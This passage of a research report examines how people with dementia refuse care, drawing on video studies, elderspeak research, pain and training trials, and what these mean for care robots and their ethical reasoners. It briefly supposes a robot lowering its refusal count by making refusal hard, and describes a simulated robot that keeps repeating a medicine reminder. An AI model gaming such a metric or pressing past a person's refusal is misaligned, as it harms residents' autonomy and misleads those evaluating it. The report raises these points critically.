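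These records are also a poor measure of how often residents refuse care. A code of 0 covers both a resident who accepted everything and one who refused in line with a known preference. Ten refusals in one day count the same as one, because the item counts days. The page for CMS's *Minimum Data Set (MDS) 3.0 Resident Assessment Instrument (RAI) Manual* (2025) lists the main changes in the edition that took effect in October 2025, and this item isn't among them.

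### Three hours of film

The UK video study gives a more direct count, although it is small. Backhouse and colleagues filmed 26 sessions, about three hours in total, in 2019 and early 2020. The sessions involved 14 pairs of a carer and a person with dementia, nine in care homes (14 sessions) and five in family homes (12 sessions). The most common activities were tooth cleaning (seven recordings) and nail cutting (five).

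The researchers divided the film into five-minute sections and dropped any leftover shorter than two and a half minutes, leaving 44 sections. At least one refusal behaviour occurred in 14 of them (32%). The most common form was saying no in care homes and pushing away in families. In 66% of sections, the person receiving care mostly took an active part in it.

Backhouse and colleagues also coded how people seemed to feel:

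| Share of sections in which the person showed | Care homes | Family homes |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure (a smile or laugh) | 54% | 35% |
| Discomfort (a wince or grimace) | 38% | 35% |
| Anxiety (such as hand-wringing or rocking) | 8% | 10% |

Discomfort was slightly more common than refusal overall. The researchers noticed that discomfort, anxiety and refusal often occurred together, but a robot that treated every sign of discomfort as a refusal would still sometimes be wrong.

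The 32% could be higher or lower than the rate in care homes generally. Carers volunteered and chose activities they thought neither they nor the other person would mind having filmed. The researchers left out bathing and using the toilet, which may provoke stronger emotions. But they also deliberately recruited some people whose carers had reported refusals and some whose carers hadn't, so the mix reflects the study's design. One family pair supplied 48 minutes of film, more than half the footage from family homes, so the finding about pushing away may depend heavily on that one person.

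A refusal episode runs from the first sign of opposition to its resolution, so one long episode can fill three five-minute sections, and a single section can contain three short episodes.

### Surveys, meals and hospital wards

The film study drew its participants from the survey of 130 pairs, in which Backhouse and colleagues asked carers which of 13 behaviours had occurred in the previous month. The list included verbal refusals, clamping the jaw and pushing the carer away. Of the 129 carers who answered, 88 (68%) reported at least one behaviour, and those 88 reported an average of 4.4 kinds. People with higher agitation scores tended to show more kinds, even after the researchers allowed for each person's level of dependence.

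Backhouse and colleagues conclude that refusals are about as prevalent in care homes as in families. Their statistical model supports this for the number of kinds of behaviour, but their table shows a difference in whether any refusals were reported at all. Of the 24 care-home staff, 22 (92%) reported some, compared with 66 of the 105 relatives (63%). These raw counts come from a small care-home group and aren't adjusted for differences between the people receiving care, but they are still a reason not to treat the two settings as interchangeable.

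Residents show a lot of refusal behaviour at mealtimes. In *Mealtime nonverbal behaviors in nursing home staff and residents with dementia*, Liu, Perkhounkova and colleagues (2022) coded 110 videos of 25 residents and 29 staff in nine American nursing homes. Of the residents' coded nonverbal behaviours, 35.7% were resistive, 33.5% were difficulties with chewing or swallowing, 20.9% were positive or neutral, and 9.9% were functional impairments. These are shares of coded behaviours, so they don't measure how long residents resisted or at how many meals.

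The sample was also weighted towards residents who resisted care. *Mealtime Interactions between Nursing Home Staff and Residents with Dementia*, which analyses language from the same parent trial, notes that the trial concentrated on residents whom staff had reported as resistive. It adds that resistance may be the only form of communication left to someone who can no longer speak.

Liu, Williams and colleagues (2020) found in *Characterizing Mealtime Verbal Interactions Among Nursing Home Staff and Residents With Dementia* that residents produced only 23.5% of the utterances in the same 110 videos, and that 14.9% of those were negative. Negative remarks by residents were therefore about 3.5% of everything said. A robot that relied on speech alone to detect refusals would have had few cues.

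Newer films cover whole meals. Liu, Lee and Suh (2024), in *MEALTIME BEHAVIORS AND FOOD INTAKE IN OLDER ADULTS WITH DEMENTIA*, coded 9,424 behaviours by 12 residents over 197 meals. Of these, 21% were resistive, or about ten per meal and one every four minutes. Lee and Liu (2025), in *Staff care approaches are associated with mealtime behaviors in older adults*, coded 241 full meals with 17 residents, 88% of them men. More than half of the care-home residents in the UK films are women, so the two groups differ in sex ratio as well as country.

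Hospital figures are higher than those from the UK films, but they are based on whole encounters. Shaw, Ward and colleagues (2021) observed 88 encounters between 16 patients and 53 nursing staff in one American hospital (*Rejection of Care in Hospitalized Persons Living With Dementia*). O'Brien, Beeke and colleagues filmed 41 encounters in a British hospital (*When people living with dementia say 'no'*).

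| Study | What the researchers counted | Share with refusal behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Backhouse and colleagues, films | Five-minute sections of personal care | 32% of 44 |
| Backhouse and colleagues, survey | Carers' reports of the past month | 68% of 129 |
| Shaw and colleagues | Hospital care encounters | 49% of 88 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Hospital encounters of about nine minutes | 68% of 41 |
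| Liu, Perkhounkova and colleagues | Residents' coded nonverbal behaviours at meals | 36% |
| Liu, Lee and Suh | Residents' coded behaviours at meals | 21% of 9,424 |

The percentages can't be ranked because a longer observation window gives a refusal more chances to appear. Similarly, how often a robot would meet a refusal depends on how often it would check.

### How people voice a refusal

O'Brien and colleagues used conversation analysis, which studies recorded talk in fine detail, including pauses of a fraction of a second. Earlier research of this kind had found that people who turn down a request usually hesitate first, then give a reason or apologise. Flat refusals are especially rare in health care. On the wards, staff made more than 600 requests, and patients with dementia refused at least once in 28 of the 41 recordings, often without softening the refusal.

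The researchers found 13 flat spoken refusals, usually just "no", across nine encounters. In six more encounters, patients refused flatly with their bodies, for example by closing their mouths against a spoon or pulling a hand away from a needle. In fourteen encounters, patients softened their refusals by giving a reason. Some couldn't do what staff asked, or thought they couldn't. One patient, asked to march her legs up and down, said "how could I?" and explained that she had hurt herself sitting in a chair that morning. Others didn't want to, or saw no need.

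In one exchange, a patient delays care without saying no. The nurse calls her Mary, pauses for 0.4 seconds and asks to look at her arm, which is in plaster. Mary asks why, and what's up with it. The nurse tells her that she broke it, and Mary denies it.

O'Brien and colleagues class this as a softened refusal, because Mary sees no need for what the nurse wants to do. Yet each of her turns is also a sensible response from someone who doesn't remember breaking her arm. Her first turn is a request for information, and the nurse treats it as one. Only her second turn shows that they disagree about the facts. A program would have to decide when, if ever, to register a refusal, and what Mary was refusing, since she hasn't objected to anyone touching her arm.

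When a patient didn't respond at all, neither the staff member nor the analysts could tell whether the patient was rejecting the request, was unable to answer or hadn't understood. O'Brien and colleagues classed these cases as ambiguous and left them out of the analysis. The analysts could replay recordings and discuss them in monthly group sessions, which a carer at the bedside can't do.

How staff word a request affects what observers record. One nurse began "I was just wondering if I could help you", then offered to relieve the pressure on the patient's bottom. After a second's silence, the patient said "no". The nurse had asked as if they had little right to go ahead, which made it easier to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues found that patients agreed more often when staff spoke as if they had a stronger right to ask and made the task sound easier. A ward where staff always ask in that way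 might record fewer refusals even if its patients are no more willing. NIHR, the research body that funded the work, stresses in its summary that no way of asking overrides a patient's right to refuse.

Other observational studies suggest that refusal can be routine. *Taking a shower* (2014) examines how three caregivers in two Swedish nursing homes got residents to shower, which residents regularly refused to do, and describes less imposing ways of doing it. O'Brien and colleagues cite *Routines of resistance*, an ethnography of acute hospital wards by Featherstone, Northcott and Bridges, as having found refusal everywhere. *I want to get out. . . I've got a child at home* (Pilnick, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) studies distress among hospital patients with dementia who don't share the staff's reality. A person who believes that a small child is waiting at home has good reason to refuse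 a wash, and staff can't assess that reason from the refusal alone.

### How well coders agree

Trained observers can agree closely on behaviour. In the UK video study, two researchers independently rated the first five minutes of all 26 recordings. Backhouse and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

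A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders each mark 32% of sections as containing a refusal. They would agree by chance on 0.32² + 0.68², or about 56%, of sections. They would have to agree on about 96% to reach a kappa of 0.9.

Agreement between the two researchers averaged 0.905 for how long refusal behaviours lasted, 0.728 for how intense they were, and 0.772 for the person's engagement. They discussed their disagreements and rewatched the recordings until they reached a consensus. One of them then rated the remaining 18 sections alone.

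These scores are good, particularly for duration, but they measure agreement about what people did. Two coders could agree on every word and gesture in the film of the angry woman and the toothbrush and still disagree about whether she ever assented. A high kappa on this scale doesn't show that anyone can reliably identify a considered refusal.

### What a 90% detector would get wrong

A robot in a care home would have to do this work automatically, and its errors would depend heavily on how common refusals are. As an illustration, assume that a detector checks five-minute sections of care. It raises an alarm in 90% of sections that contain a refusal and stays silent in 90% of those that don't. The 90% is an assumption, not a measurement of any real system. If a share *p* of sections contains a refusal, the share of alarms that are true is:

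0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*))

The table applies this to 1,000 sections, first at the 32% from the UK films and then at an assumed 5%. The lower figure might suit a robot that is on duty all day, including many hours without any hands-on care.

| Per 1,000 sections | 32% contain a refusal | 5% contain a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 320 | 50 |
| True alarms | 288 | 45 |
| Missed refusals | 32 | 5 |
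| False alarms | 68 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 81% | 32% |
| Kappa between detector and truth | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but two out of three alarms in the second are false because it has many more sections without a refusal. Overall accuracy is a bad way to judge a detector, since one that never raised an alarm would be right 95% of the time in the second column. To get back to 81% true alarms, the detector would have to stay silent in about 99% of the sections without a refusal.

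Waiting for a second alarm would help only if the detector's errors were independent, in which case two alarms in a row at the 5% rate would be right about 81% of the time. But a resident whose stiff joints keep her arms against her body may set off the detector every time someone dresses her, so later alarms would add little information to the first.

A program that takes "refused" as a yes/no input, as the Value Driven Agent does with its ten perceptions, treats an alarm that is 81% likely to be correct the same as one that is 32% likely to be. If the agent used this detector during medication rounds where 5% of sections contained a refusal, about two thirds of its refusal inputs would be wrong. If its battery were full and it had already given a reminder, it would warn the patient after every refusal input, whether or not the input was correct.

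Adjusting the detector to raise fewer false alarms would make it miss more refusals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the care task and on what the robot does after an alarm. If the robot only pauses and asks, a false alarm delays care by a few seconds. If it sends a report to the overseer, a false alarm puts a refusal on the record of someone who didn't refuse. A missed refusal during a medicine reminder may lead to another reminder, but during mouth care the robot may have a brush in the mouth of someone who is trying to stop it.

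Even a perfect detector would supply only part of what CMS asks nursing-home staff to find out. It would raise the same alarm for both residents who decline physiotherapy after hip surgery, the one who has decided against it and the one who wants to walk but is afraid of falling.

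## How distress and the carer's conduct shape a refusal

People often resist just after a carer has done something to them. *Elderspeak communication and pain severity as modifiable factors to rejection of care* (Shaw, Ward and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of each of the 13 behaviours on the resistiveness scale, and ten of the examples mention what a member of staff is doing at the time. One patient curls up during a bed bath, another pulls an arm away during a blood draw, and another kicks as a caregiver approaches. If the approach helps cause the kick, a robot's manner will affect how many refusals it has to reason about. Nursing researchers have studied this possibility mainly by looking at how staff talk.

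### Elderspeak in 80 films

Elderspeak is speech to older adults that resembles baby talk. *The two faces of elderspeak* (2026) lists features including slow speech, high pitch, exaggerated intonation, pet names and "we" in place of "you". It gives the example of a caregiver who says "we're going to put our sweater on now, aren't we?" while helping someone dress. Staff usually mean this kindly, and some social scientists have recommended parts of it to win cooperation from people with dementia.

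Kristine Williams, a nursing researcher at the University of Kansas, and her colleagues examined the effects of elderspeak in a 2009 study. Pedagogy Education's *Elderspeak Communication* reprints parts of it. The team filmed 80 interactions between nursing-home residents and staff during bathing, dressing, mouth care and other daily activities. The films showed 20 residents and, according to the 2025 review *Communication strategies for delivering personalised dementia care and support*, 52 staff. Coders went through the films frame by frame, labelled staff communication as normal talk, silence or elderspeak, and marked when residents resisted. The team then estimated how likely resistance was after each type of communication. HealthDay's *Don't Treat Alzheimer's Patients Like Children* gives the probabilities from a conference presentation of the work. The last column is a new calculation,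 in which the odds are the probability of resistance divided by the probability of no resistance.

| What staff were doing | Probability of resistance | Odds, relative to normal talk |
|---|---|---|
| Normal talk | 0.26 | 1 |
| Silence | 0.36 | 1.6 |
| Elderspeak | 0.55 | 3.5 |

Resistance was about twice as likely after elderspeak as after normal talk. How often residents resisted after silence matters for machines, because a robot that silently lifts someone's arm would avoid elderspeak but might still startle the person. However, staff may also fall silent during the awkward parts of a task, which residents could dislike for reasons other than the silence.

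Residents varied widely around the average. Several resisted almost all the time or almost never, so the way staff spoke to them seemed to make little difference. Normal talk was also uncommon, so the lowest probability is based on less data.

Williams believes that residents hear the condescension and resist because they can't put their objection into words. In the University of Kansas Medical Center's *Baby Talk is NOT for Older Adults*, she calls this an unmet need. The films fit that explanation, but they can't show what a resident understood. Residents might instead resist because a sing-song voice is harder to follow.

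Cunningham and Williams (2007) had already studied elderspeak and resistance together in *A Case Study of Resistiveness to Care and Elderspeak*. They couldn't control the time of day, medication, care activity or staff characteristics, so a shower that everyone dreaded could have increased both elderspeak and resistance.

### Prompts, praise and tone

Roth, Stevens and colleagues (2002), in *Timed-Event Sequential Analysis of Agitation in Nursing Home Residents*, observed 66 residents during personal care, before and after their nursing assistants were trained in communication and managing behaviour. Among the 30 residents who had at least six episodes of agitation or disruptive vocalisation before the training, an episode was more likely to begin after a simple verbal prompt (p = .03) and less likely after a positive statement (p = .02).

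After the training, prompts no longer preceded agitation more often than expected in the 20 residents who still had enough episodes to analyse. Roth and colleagues conclude that the staff's prompts had improved. That is plausible, since agitation also fell and staff made more positive statements, but an analysis of 20 people can miss an association that an analysis of 30 would detect. Agitation is also a broader category than refusal. But a medicine reminder is a simple verbal prompt, so this study is closer to what the Andersons' robots do than the elderspeak research is.

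Tone is harder to code than a pet name, so researchers ask listeners to rate it. Shaw, Ward and Weimar (2023), in *DO OLDER ADULTS APPRAISE ELDERSPEAK COMMUNICATION AS PATRONIZING OR RESPECTFUL*, played 41 clips of hospital staff to 31 older adults, who rated how patronizing and how respectful each sounded on a scale from 1 to 5. Some clips contained one feature of elderspeak, such as a pet name, and others combined it with an exaggerated voice, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the words from that of the delivery. However, the listeners weren't the patients in the clips, and a remark can sound patronizing to a bystander without leading the patient to refuse care.

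Refusal also varies with the carer's general manner. In the data from 250 people with dementia, Regier and colleagues found more rejection of care where the carer communicated more negatively and the relationship was more distant. These may cause the rejection or result from it. A daughter whose mother has pushed her away every morning for a year, for example, may well become curt.

### Training staff in 13 nursing homes

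The best test so far is a randomized trial of training staff to avoid elderspeak. In *A Communication Intervention to Reduce Resistiveness in Dementia Care*, Williams, Perkhounkova and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 13 nursing homes to training or a control group. The training took three one-hour sessions and concentrated on nursing assistants, who watched 20 recordings of good and bad communication and learned to monitor their own speech.

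The team filmed 42 pairs drawn from 29 staff and 27 people with dementia. It filmed them before or after the training, or both, and again three months later. The percentages below are shares of the filmed interaction time.

| | Before | Change after training | Change at three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elderspeak | 34.6% | −13.6 points | −12.2 points |
| Resistance | 35.7% | −15.3 points | −13.4 points |

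Resistance fell by more than two fifths, but this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because the table compares films over time, not trained homes with untrained ones. The changes also varied widely. For resistance, the standard deviation of the first change was 32.4 points, about twice the average fall, so some residents probably resisted more afterwards.

The trial's statistical model suggests a smaller effect. It attributes a fall of 12.2 points in elderspeak to the training (p = .028). Each point by which elderspeak fell then went with a fall of 0.43 points in resistance. Multiplying the two gives a fall of about 5 points in resistance that the training might have produced through elderspeak:

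12.2 × 0.43 ≈ 5.2

This multiplication is a rough calculation made for this report, not a result from the trial. Some of the remaining fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of people chosen for an extreme score to score closer to average the next time. The trial concentrated on residents whom staff had reported as resistive, and those who began with more resistance improved more.

Randomization supports only the first of the two links in that calculation, that the training changed how staff spoke. It should have balanced out earlier differences between the homes, although with only 13 homes, some could remain by chance. The trial did not randomize elderspeak itself, so the second link could have other explanations. The training may also have made staff more patient, and a resident who is having a good day may be easier to talk to normally. The trial was also open label, according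 to the registry entry on trials.co, so participants knew who had received the training.

The training's effects may not reach every activity. *Mealtime Interactions between Nursing Home Staff and Residents with Dementia*, which studied residents from this trial, found no association between the training and the language features it measured. One possible reason is that the training addressed care in general and included little about meals.

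A much larger trial has tested an online version. Tundra Space's *Changing Talk Online Training (CHATO)* lists 5,043 participants and a completion date of 31 May 2026. Coleman, Jaros and colleagues (2025), in *CHATO National Trial*, reviewed notes from 75 closing meetings with managers to examine how acceptable the training was and how homes put it into practice. The review did not cover how residents behaved.

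### Pain on the ward

A carer who speaks well can still cause a patient pain, and Shaw and colleagues examined both pain and speech in the hospital study. Patients rejected care in 48.9% of encounters, but the study enrolled only patients with dementia who had already rejected care since admission, so this percentage doesn't apply to every patient with dementia on those wards. Elderspeak occurred in 96.6% of encounters but took up only 11.7% of the time.

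An observer rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 based on breathing, sounds, facial expression, body language and how easily staff could console the patient. A score of 2 or more counted as pain, and about half of the encounters reached that level. After the researchers adjusted for elderspeak and gender, a pain score one point lower was associated with 73% lower odds of rejecting care.

Cutting the odds that a patient rejects care lowers the probability by a smaller percentage, especially when rejection was likely to begin with. If a patient has a 49% chance of rejecting care, cutting the odds by 73% reduces the chance to about 21%. If the chance is 90%, the same cut reduces it only to about 71%.

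The estimate for elderspeak looks even larger, at 77% lower odds for a ten-point reduction, but the average was only 11.7%, so a reduction that large would remove most of it. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 32% to 97%. In Shaw and colleagues' earlier analysis of the same study, one unit less pain was associated with 63% lower odds, and a 15-point reduction in elderspeak with 62% lower odds, equivalent to about 48% for ten points. The direction is the same in both analyses, but the size of the estimates depends heavily on the model.

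Part of the association between pain and rejection of care may come from how the researchers measured them. One person scored both in every encounter, and the two scales overlap. If a patient whimpers while nurses turn her in bed, the whimper counts as crying on the resistiveness scale and could also raise her pain score. *Pain agitation and behavioural problems in people with dementia* (2021) warns that some observational pain scales give many false positives and may pick up fear, frustration or anger.

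"One unit less pain" may therefore mean one unit less visible distress. The difference matters to a carer because a painkiller won't help someone who is frightened of the nurse. But pain is common enough in this study that a carer should check for it before treating a refusal as a decision. The model predicted that elderspeak would make less difference to whether patients rejected care when their pain was severe.

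### Which comes first

Resistance could provoke elderspeak instead. A nurse whose patient starts crying might say "it's all right, sweetie", and the two would then be correlated in a study that records only how much of each occurred. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't show which causes which. They point out that in the 2009 films, staff were less likely to use elderspeak while a resident was resisting than while the resident was cooperating or neutral. That counts against the idea that staff mainly use it to soothe people who are already resisting.

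The order of events doesn't settle the cause. A carer who remembers yesterday's struggle may switch to baby talk, known as elderspeak, before she starts undressing the resident. If he then resists because he hates being cold, the film will show elderspeak before the resistance even though it didn't cause it.

| Design | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Association across encounters (the hospital study) | That the measured differences in pain and gender explain the whole association | Resistance provoking elderspeak |
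| Sequence analysis (the 2009 films; Roth and colleagues) | That the resistance on film caused the words before it | Earlier struggles, or an unpleasant task that affects both people |
| Randomized training (the 13 homes) | That existing differences between homes explain the change in staff speech, apart from chance | Whether reduced elderspeak or some other result of the training lowered resistance |

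The 2025 review of communication strategies classifies the 2009 study as cross-sectional, yet summarises it as showing that elderspeak "led to increased resistance to care". Williams's team, however, wrote that establishing cause and effect would require a study that deliberately varied how staff communicate.

Stanyon, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of care assistant communication style on communicative behaviours*, filmed the same pairs of residents and care workers during morning care in an English care home with the usual communication, with direct instructions, and with extra time for the resident to respond. Comparing each pair with itself keeps stable differences between people from affecting the results. However, there were only three pairs, so one resident's bad morning could change the result. The study also measured compliance with instructions, which isn't the same as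 willingness.

Together, these studies make it likely that carers cause some of the refusals they encounter, but the studies don't reliably estimate how many.

### When care goes well

Backhouse and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why some approaches work in a realist synthesis, a review of what makes an intervention succeed, for whom and in what conditions. They drew on 71 sources and 15 interviews and arranged the evidence into eight theories. Each theory links something the carer does to a response in the person with dementia, and that response to a greater chance of accepting care.

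Their central theory is that people accept care when they trust the carer and feel safe. Feeling in control, connecting well with the carer and finding the task manageable all contribute to this. In practice, a carer might knock, give her name, chat before mentioning a wash, and deal with any pain. She would then explain each step, hand over the flannel and stop if the person asked her to.

One man interviewed, who cared for his spouse, thought that you can't give people with dementia a choice, whereas a care-home worker thought that even explaining what comes next gives back some control. Most evidence favours an unhurried pace, but a home-care worker described people who will allow care only once, so she has to change a pad quickly or lose the chance. Some publications recommended arranging the next visit before leaving, but Backhouse and colleagues dropped that advice after another worker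 said her client became unsettled whenever she arrived late. Arranging visits ahead might work better with a robot that arrives on time.

The recommended wording is surprisingly close to elderspeak. The table compares examples from Shaw and colleagues' hospital coding with advice from the synthesis.

| Feature | Example coded as elderspeak | Advice in the synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Playing down the task | "I'm just gonna borrow one of your toes, okay?" | Say "just" or "a quick wash" |
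| Speaking as "we" | "Nope, we are gonna stay in bed though" | Say "shall we?" or "let's" |
| Short phrases | "Sit back. Sit down." | Use clear, short instructions |

The difference is fairly clear in the second row, where "Shall we?" invites an answer and the nurse's "we" overrules one. There is hardly any difference in the first row, and the synthesis has separate guidance telling carers not to use elderspeak. Some features that researchers count as elderspeak may therefore be harmless or even helpful in some contexts. A developer couldn't make a robot respectful just by giving it a list of banned words.

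The synthesis is more useful for suggesting explanations than for measuring them. Only a handful of its sources were rated high for rigour. Only one of the 15 people interviewed had dementia, and all 15 were White British. The synthesis also leaves out staffing levels and care cultures, although a carer with ten minutes per resident can't easily follow the advice to go at the person's own pace.

### How a refusal escalates

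Fear can start an episode before anyone touches the person. Someone who doesn't recognise the carer, or doesn't understand why a stranger is unbuttoning her clothes, has reason to pull away. The carer may then hold her arm to finish the task. This turns an unclear threat into a physical one, and she may hit out to get free. Shaw and colleagues call rejection of care a form of reactive aggression, a response to what somebody else does. They add that paid caregivers often use physical restraint or drugs and rarely stop the task or come back to it later.

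The toothbrush recording followed a similar course, though without any blows. The woman went from grudging agreement to anger while her carer kept trying. The recording doesn't prove that the carer's persistence caused the anger, because nobody filmed the same morning with a carer who stopped. A single label for the whole episode would still be misleading, because the carer might have needed only to pause at her first "I don't want to" but should have stopped when she shouted.

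Among the sources in the synthesis, Jablonski and colleagues treat resistance to mouth care as a response to perceived threat, and their method tries to reduce that threat before and during brushing. The synthesis recommends eye contact as a way to connect, unless the person is refusing. Eye contact that reassures someone at the start may feel like a challenge once she is frightened.

Shame is harder to observe. Personal care exposes people's bodies to others, sometimes to strangers or their own children, and the synthesis advises carers to protect privacy and dignity. But the resistiveness scale has no item for shame. A resident who pulls a towel back over herself may be ashamed or cold, and an observer would record the same movement either way. Claims that shame turns into anger during care rest mostly on carers' inferences, so they are less well supported than claims about speech or pain.

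### The robot's part in the conflict

The Value Driven Agent has a perception for "refused medication" but none for how it asked the patient to take it. Its input would be the same whether it had reminded her politely or interrupted her in a patronizing voice while she was in pain. The Andersons treat too many reminders as a violation of autonomy, but their scores don't represent the possibility that a reminder caused the refusal.

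In the published example, the agent then warns the patient that it will notify the overseer. Backhouse and colleagues report that controlling communication is associated with more refusals. The warning could frighten or anger the patient and lead to another refusal, and the agent would have no record of having contributed to it.

A test that begins with a refusal can't detect this fault. Suppose two robots each carry out 100 care tasks. Robot A uses elderspeak and robot B talks normally, and residents refuse as often as the 2009 probabilities suggest. Robot A's reasoner handles 95% of refusals correctly, compared with 90% for robot B's.

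| | Robot A (elderspeak) | Robot B (normal talk) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test made up only of refusals | 95% | 90% |
| Refusals in 100 tasks | 55 | 26 |
| Refusals handled wrongly | 2.75 | 2.6 |

Robot A scores higher on the test, but it causes more than twice as many conflicts and mishandles slightly more in total. The probabilities come from human carers and the accuracy figures are invented, so the example only illustrates the problem. To compare the robots fairly, an evaluator would have to count the refusals each one provokes as well as judge how it responds to them.

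Counting refusals creates a different risk, because a robot could reduce the count by making it hard to refuse. The phrasing that hospital patients agreed to more often, such as NIHR's example of "I am just going to" followed by "Is that alright?", may help someone confused by an open question. It may also lead a patient to agree who would have said no if the nurse had really asked. A robot should avoid refusals that come from pain, fear or a patronizing voice, but a resident who has decided against a bath should find it just as easy to say so.

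*Improving care interactions (and training) in nursing homes with artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a method that predicts how a resident will respond from features of both the resident and the caregiver, including the caregiver's use of infantilizing language. The method is meant to help human caregivers adapt, and it classes residents' responses as appropriate or inappropriate. An ethical reasoner would need more than this, since a refusal can be inconvenient for the carer but entirely appropriate for the resident.

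It isn't clear how far these findings apply to robots, because the studies of speech, pain and training all observed human carers. The social-robot project in the synthesis gathered the views of caregivers, not residents. In another of the synthesis's sources, Mahoney and colleagues asked 20 family caregivers what they thought of a "smart" dresser that coaches people through getting dressed. O'Connor and colleagues did study how a resident responded to a video that simulates someone's presence during meals and medication, but they studied only one resident.

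These sources can't establish whether a resident would take offence at "sweetie" from a machine, or whether a robot's touch would calm or frighten her. Designers can remove pet names from a robot's speech more easily than a manager can stop a whole staff from using them. Trust may be harder to transfer to a robot, because in the synthesis it depends on kindness and on knowing the person. A resident with advanced dementia may also not understand that the machine holding her toothbrush is there to help.

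## Harm levels, repeated refusals and the choices open to a carer

A carer who forces a wash today may face a more frightened resident tomorrow, so the merits of an action depend partly on what came before it and what comes after. The comfort-medicine case leaves both out. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) goes further, with a simulation in which the medicine can matter a little or a great deal and the resident may already have missed some doses.

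### A medicine reminder with three levels of harm

The resident and the robot are both programs in a simulated assisted-living home. The robot reminds the resident to take a medicine, and she can snooze the reminder or acknowledge it. She snoozes it once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that she hasn't taken the medicine. It can then remind her again, record the missed dose in a log that a care worker reads several times a week, or immediately alert a care worker off site, which is this simulation's version of "notify".

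The robot's two built-in rules are to obey the resident's instructions and to report her if she acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine. It may break a rule only if a store of expert opinions supports doing so and the result fits the robot's "character", a group of settings for how much weight it gives to autonomy and wellbeing and how much risk it accepts. One practitioner with over ten years' experience in care facilities provided the opinions. The robot looks up the three stored cases most similar to the current one.

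Each action has an autonomy score:

- Obeying an instruction: 1
- Recording the missed dose: 0.5
- Following up: −0.1 for each follow-up so far
- Alerting the care worker, or disobeying the resident: −0.7
- Physically restraining the resident: −1

Seven follow-ups therefore reduce autonomy as much as one alert does. The 0.5 for recording is based on the assumption that the resident means to miss the dose. If she has forgotten it, recording doesn't respect any choice of hers, and the robot can't tell from her two replies whether she has.

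The wellbeing score is harder to calculate. Ramanayake and Nallur treat wellbeing as uncertain and describe it with a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that here starts at −1, the worst score. Two numbers determine its shape: the medicine's impact *m* (1 for a painkiller, 2 for a blood-pressure tablet, 3 for insulin) and the number *d* of doses missed in a row.

α = 1.325*m*² − 9.475*m* + 18.15

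β = e^(−2.65 − *d*/2) + 0.01

The most likely wellbeing score is at the curve's peak, (α − 1)β − 1. For a painkiller with no missed doses, α is 10 and β is about 0.081, so the peak is 9 × 0.081 − 1, or about −0.27. The table gives the peaks for up to three missed doses. The program searches for the peak in steps of 0.05, so its values can differ slightly from the table's.

| Medicine | No missed dose | One | Two | Three |
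|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | −0.27 | −0.52 | −0.68 | −0.77 |
| Blood-pressure tablet | −0.72 | −0.82 | −0.87 | −0.91 |
| Insulin | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

Two missed painkillers score almost as badly as a blood-pressure tablet with no missed dose. Insulin starts so close to the bottom of the scale that further missed doses barely change its score, although a resident who has missed three doses is presumably in much more danger than one who has missed one.

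To score recording, the robot counts the current dose as missed and so moves one column to the right. To score an alert, it uses the same number without the minus sign. For a first missed painkiller, recording scores −0.52 for wellbeing and alerting scores +0.52. This assumes that an alert does as much good as the missed dose would do harm, but in practice the resident may still refuse the tablet when a care worker answers the alert.

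### What the four characters did

Ramanayake and Nallur ran six cases, pairing each of the three medicines with either zero or two earlier missed doses. In every case, the resident snoozed the reminder, acknowledged it and didn't take the medicine, until the robot reset its timer or the run ended after 29 steps.

| Medicine and earlier missed doses | Favours autonomy, avoids risk | Favours autonomy, accepts risk | Moderate | Favours wellbeing, accepts risk | Expert's advice |
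|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller, 0 | Keeps following up | Follows up, then records | Follows up, then records | Follows up, then alerts | Record |
| Blood-pressure tablet, 0 | Follows up, then alerts | Follows up, then alerts | Follows up, then alerts | Alerts at once | Alert, but later |
| Insulin, 0 | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alert at once |
| Painkiller, 2 | Keeps following up | Follows up once, then records | Keeps following up | Alerts at once | Record |
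| Blood-pressure tablet, 2 | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alert at once |
| Insulin, 2 | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alert at once |

In half the cases, the robot's character made no difference because the expert agreed with the reporting rule, so even robots that favoured autonomy were not allowed to break it.

The moderate robot's behaviour with the painkiller shows how a robot can get stuck repeating a request. A value preference of *C* out of 10 sets a floor of (*C* − 10)/10, below which that value's score may not fall. Suppose the robot's preferences are 5 for autonomy and 4 for wellbeing, which gives floors of −0.5 and −0.6. Recording scores −0.52 for wellbeing and passes if no dose has been missed before, but it scores −0.77 and fails after two missed doses. Alerting scores −0.7 for autonomy, which is below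 the floor, and it fails too once the expert also opposes it. The robot can then only keep asking, which one of the two ethicists who rated the runs found unacceptable. A human carer in that position would probably try something else.

Ramanayake and Nallur call the dilemma and its setting "deliberately simplified" and say that the implementation isn't intended for real-world use. They recommend more accurate models of wellbeing and more precise rules before anyone builds such a robot. Their ranking of the medicines matches the view of a care worker in a later Australian study, who said she would worry less about a missed Panadol than about a missed blood thinner. But untreated pain is associated with more refusals of care, so a missed painkiller could make the next day's wash harder.

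### How often residents refuse, and who refuses again

The best figures on medicines come from *Medication omission rates in New Zealand residential aged care homes* (Garratt, Kerse and colleagues, 2020), which analysed a year of electronic records for 11,015 residents. Staff didn't give 2.93% of the nearly 32 million doses dispensed, and they recorded 34.6% of those omissions as refusals, which is about one in every hundred doses dispensed.

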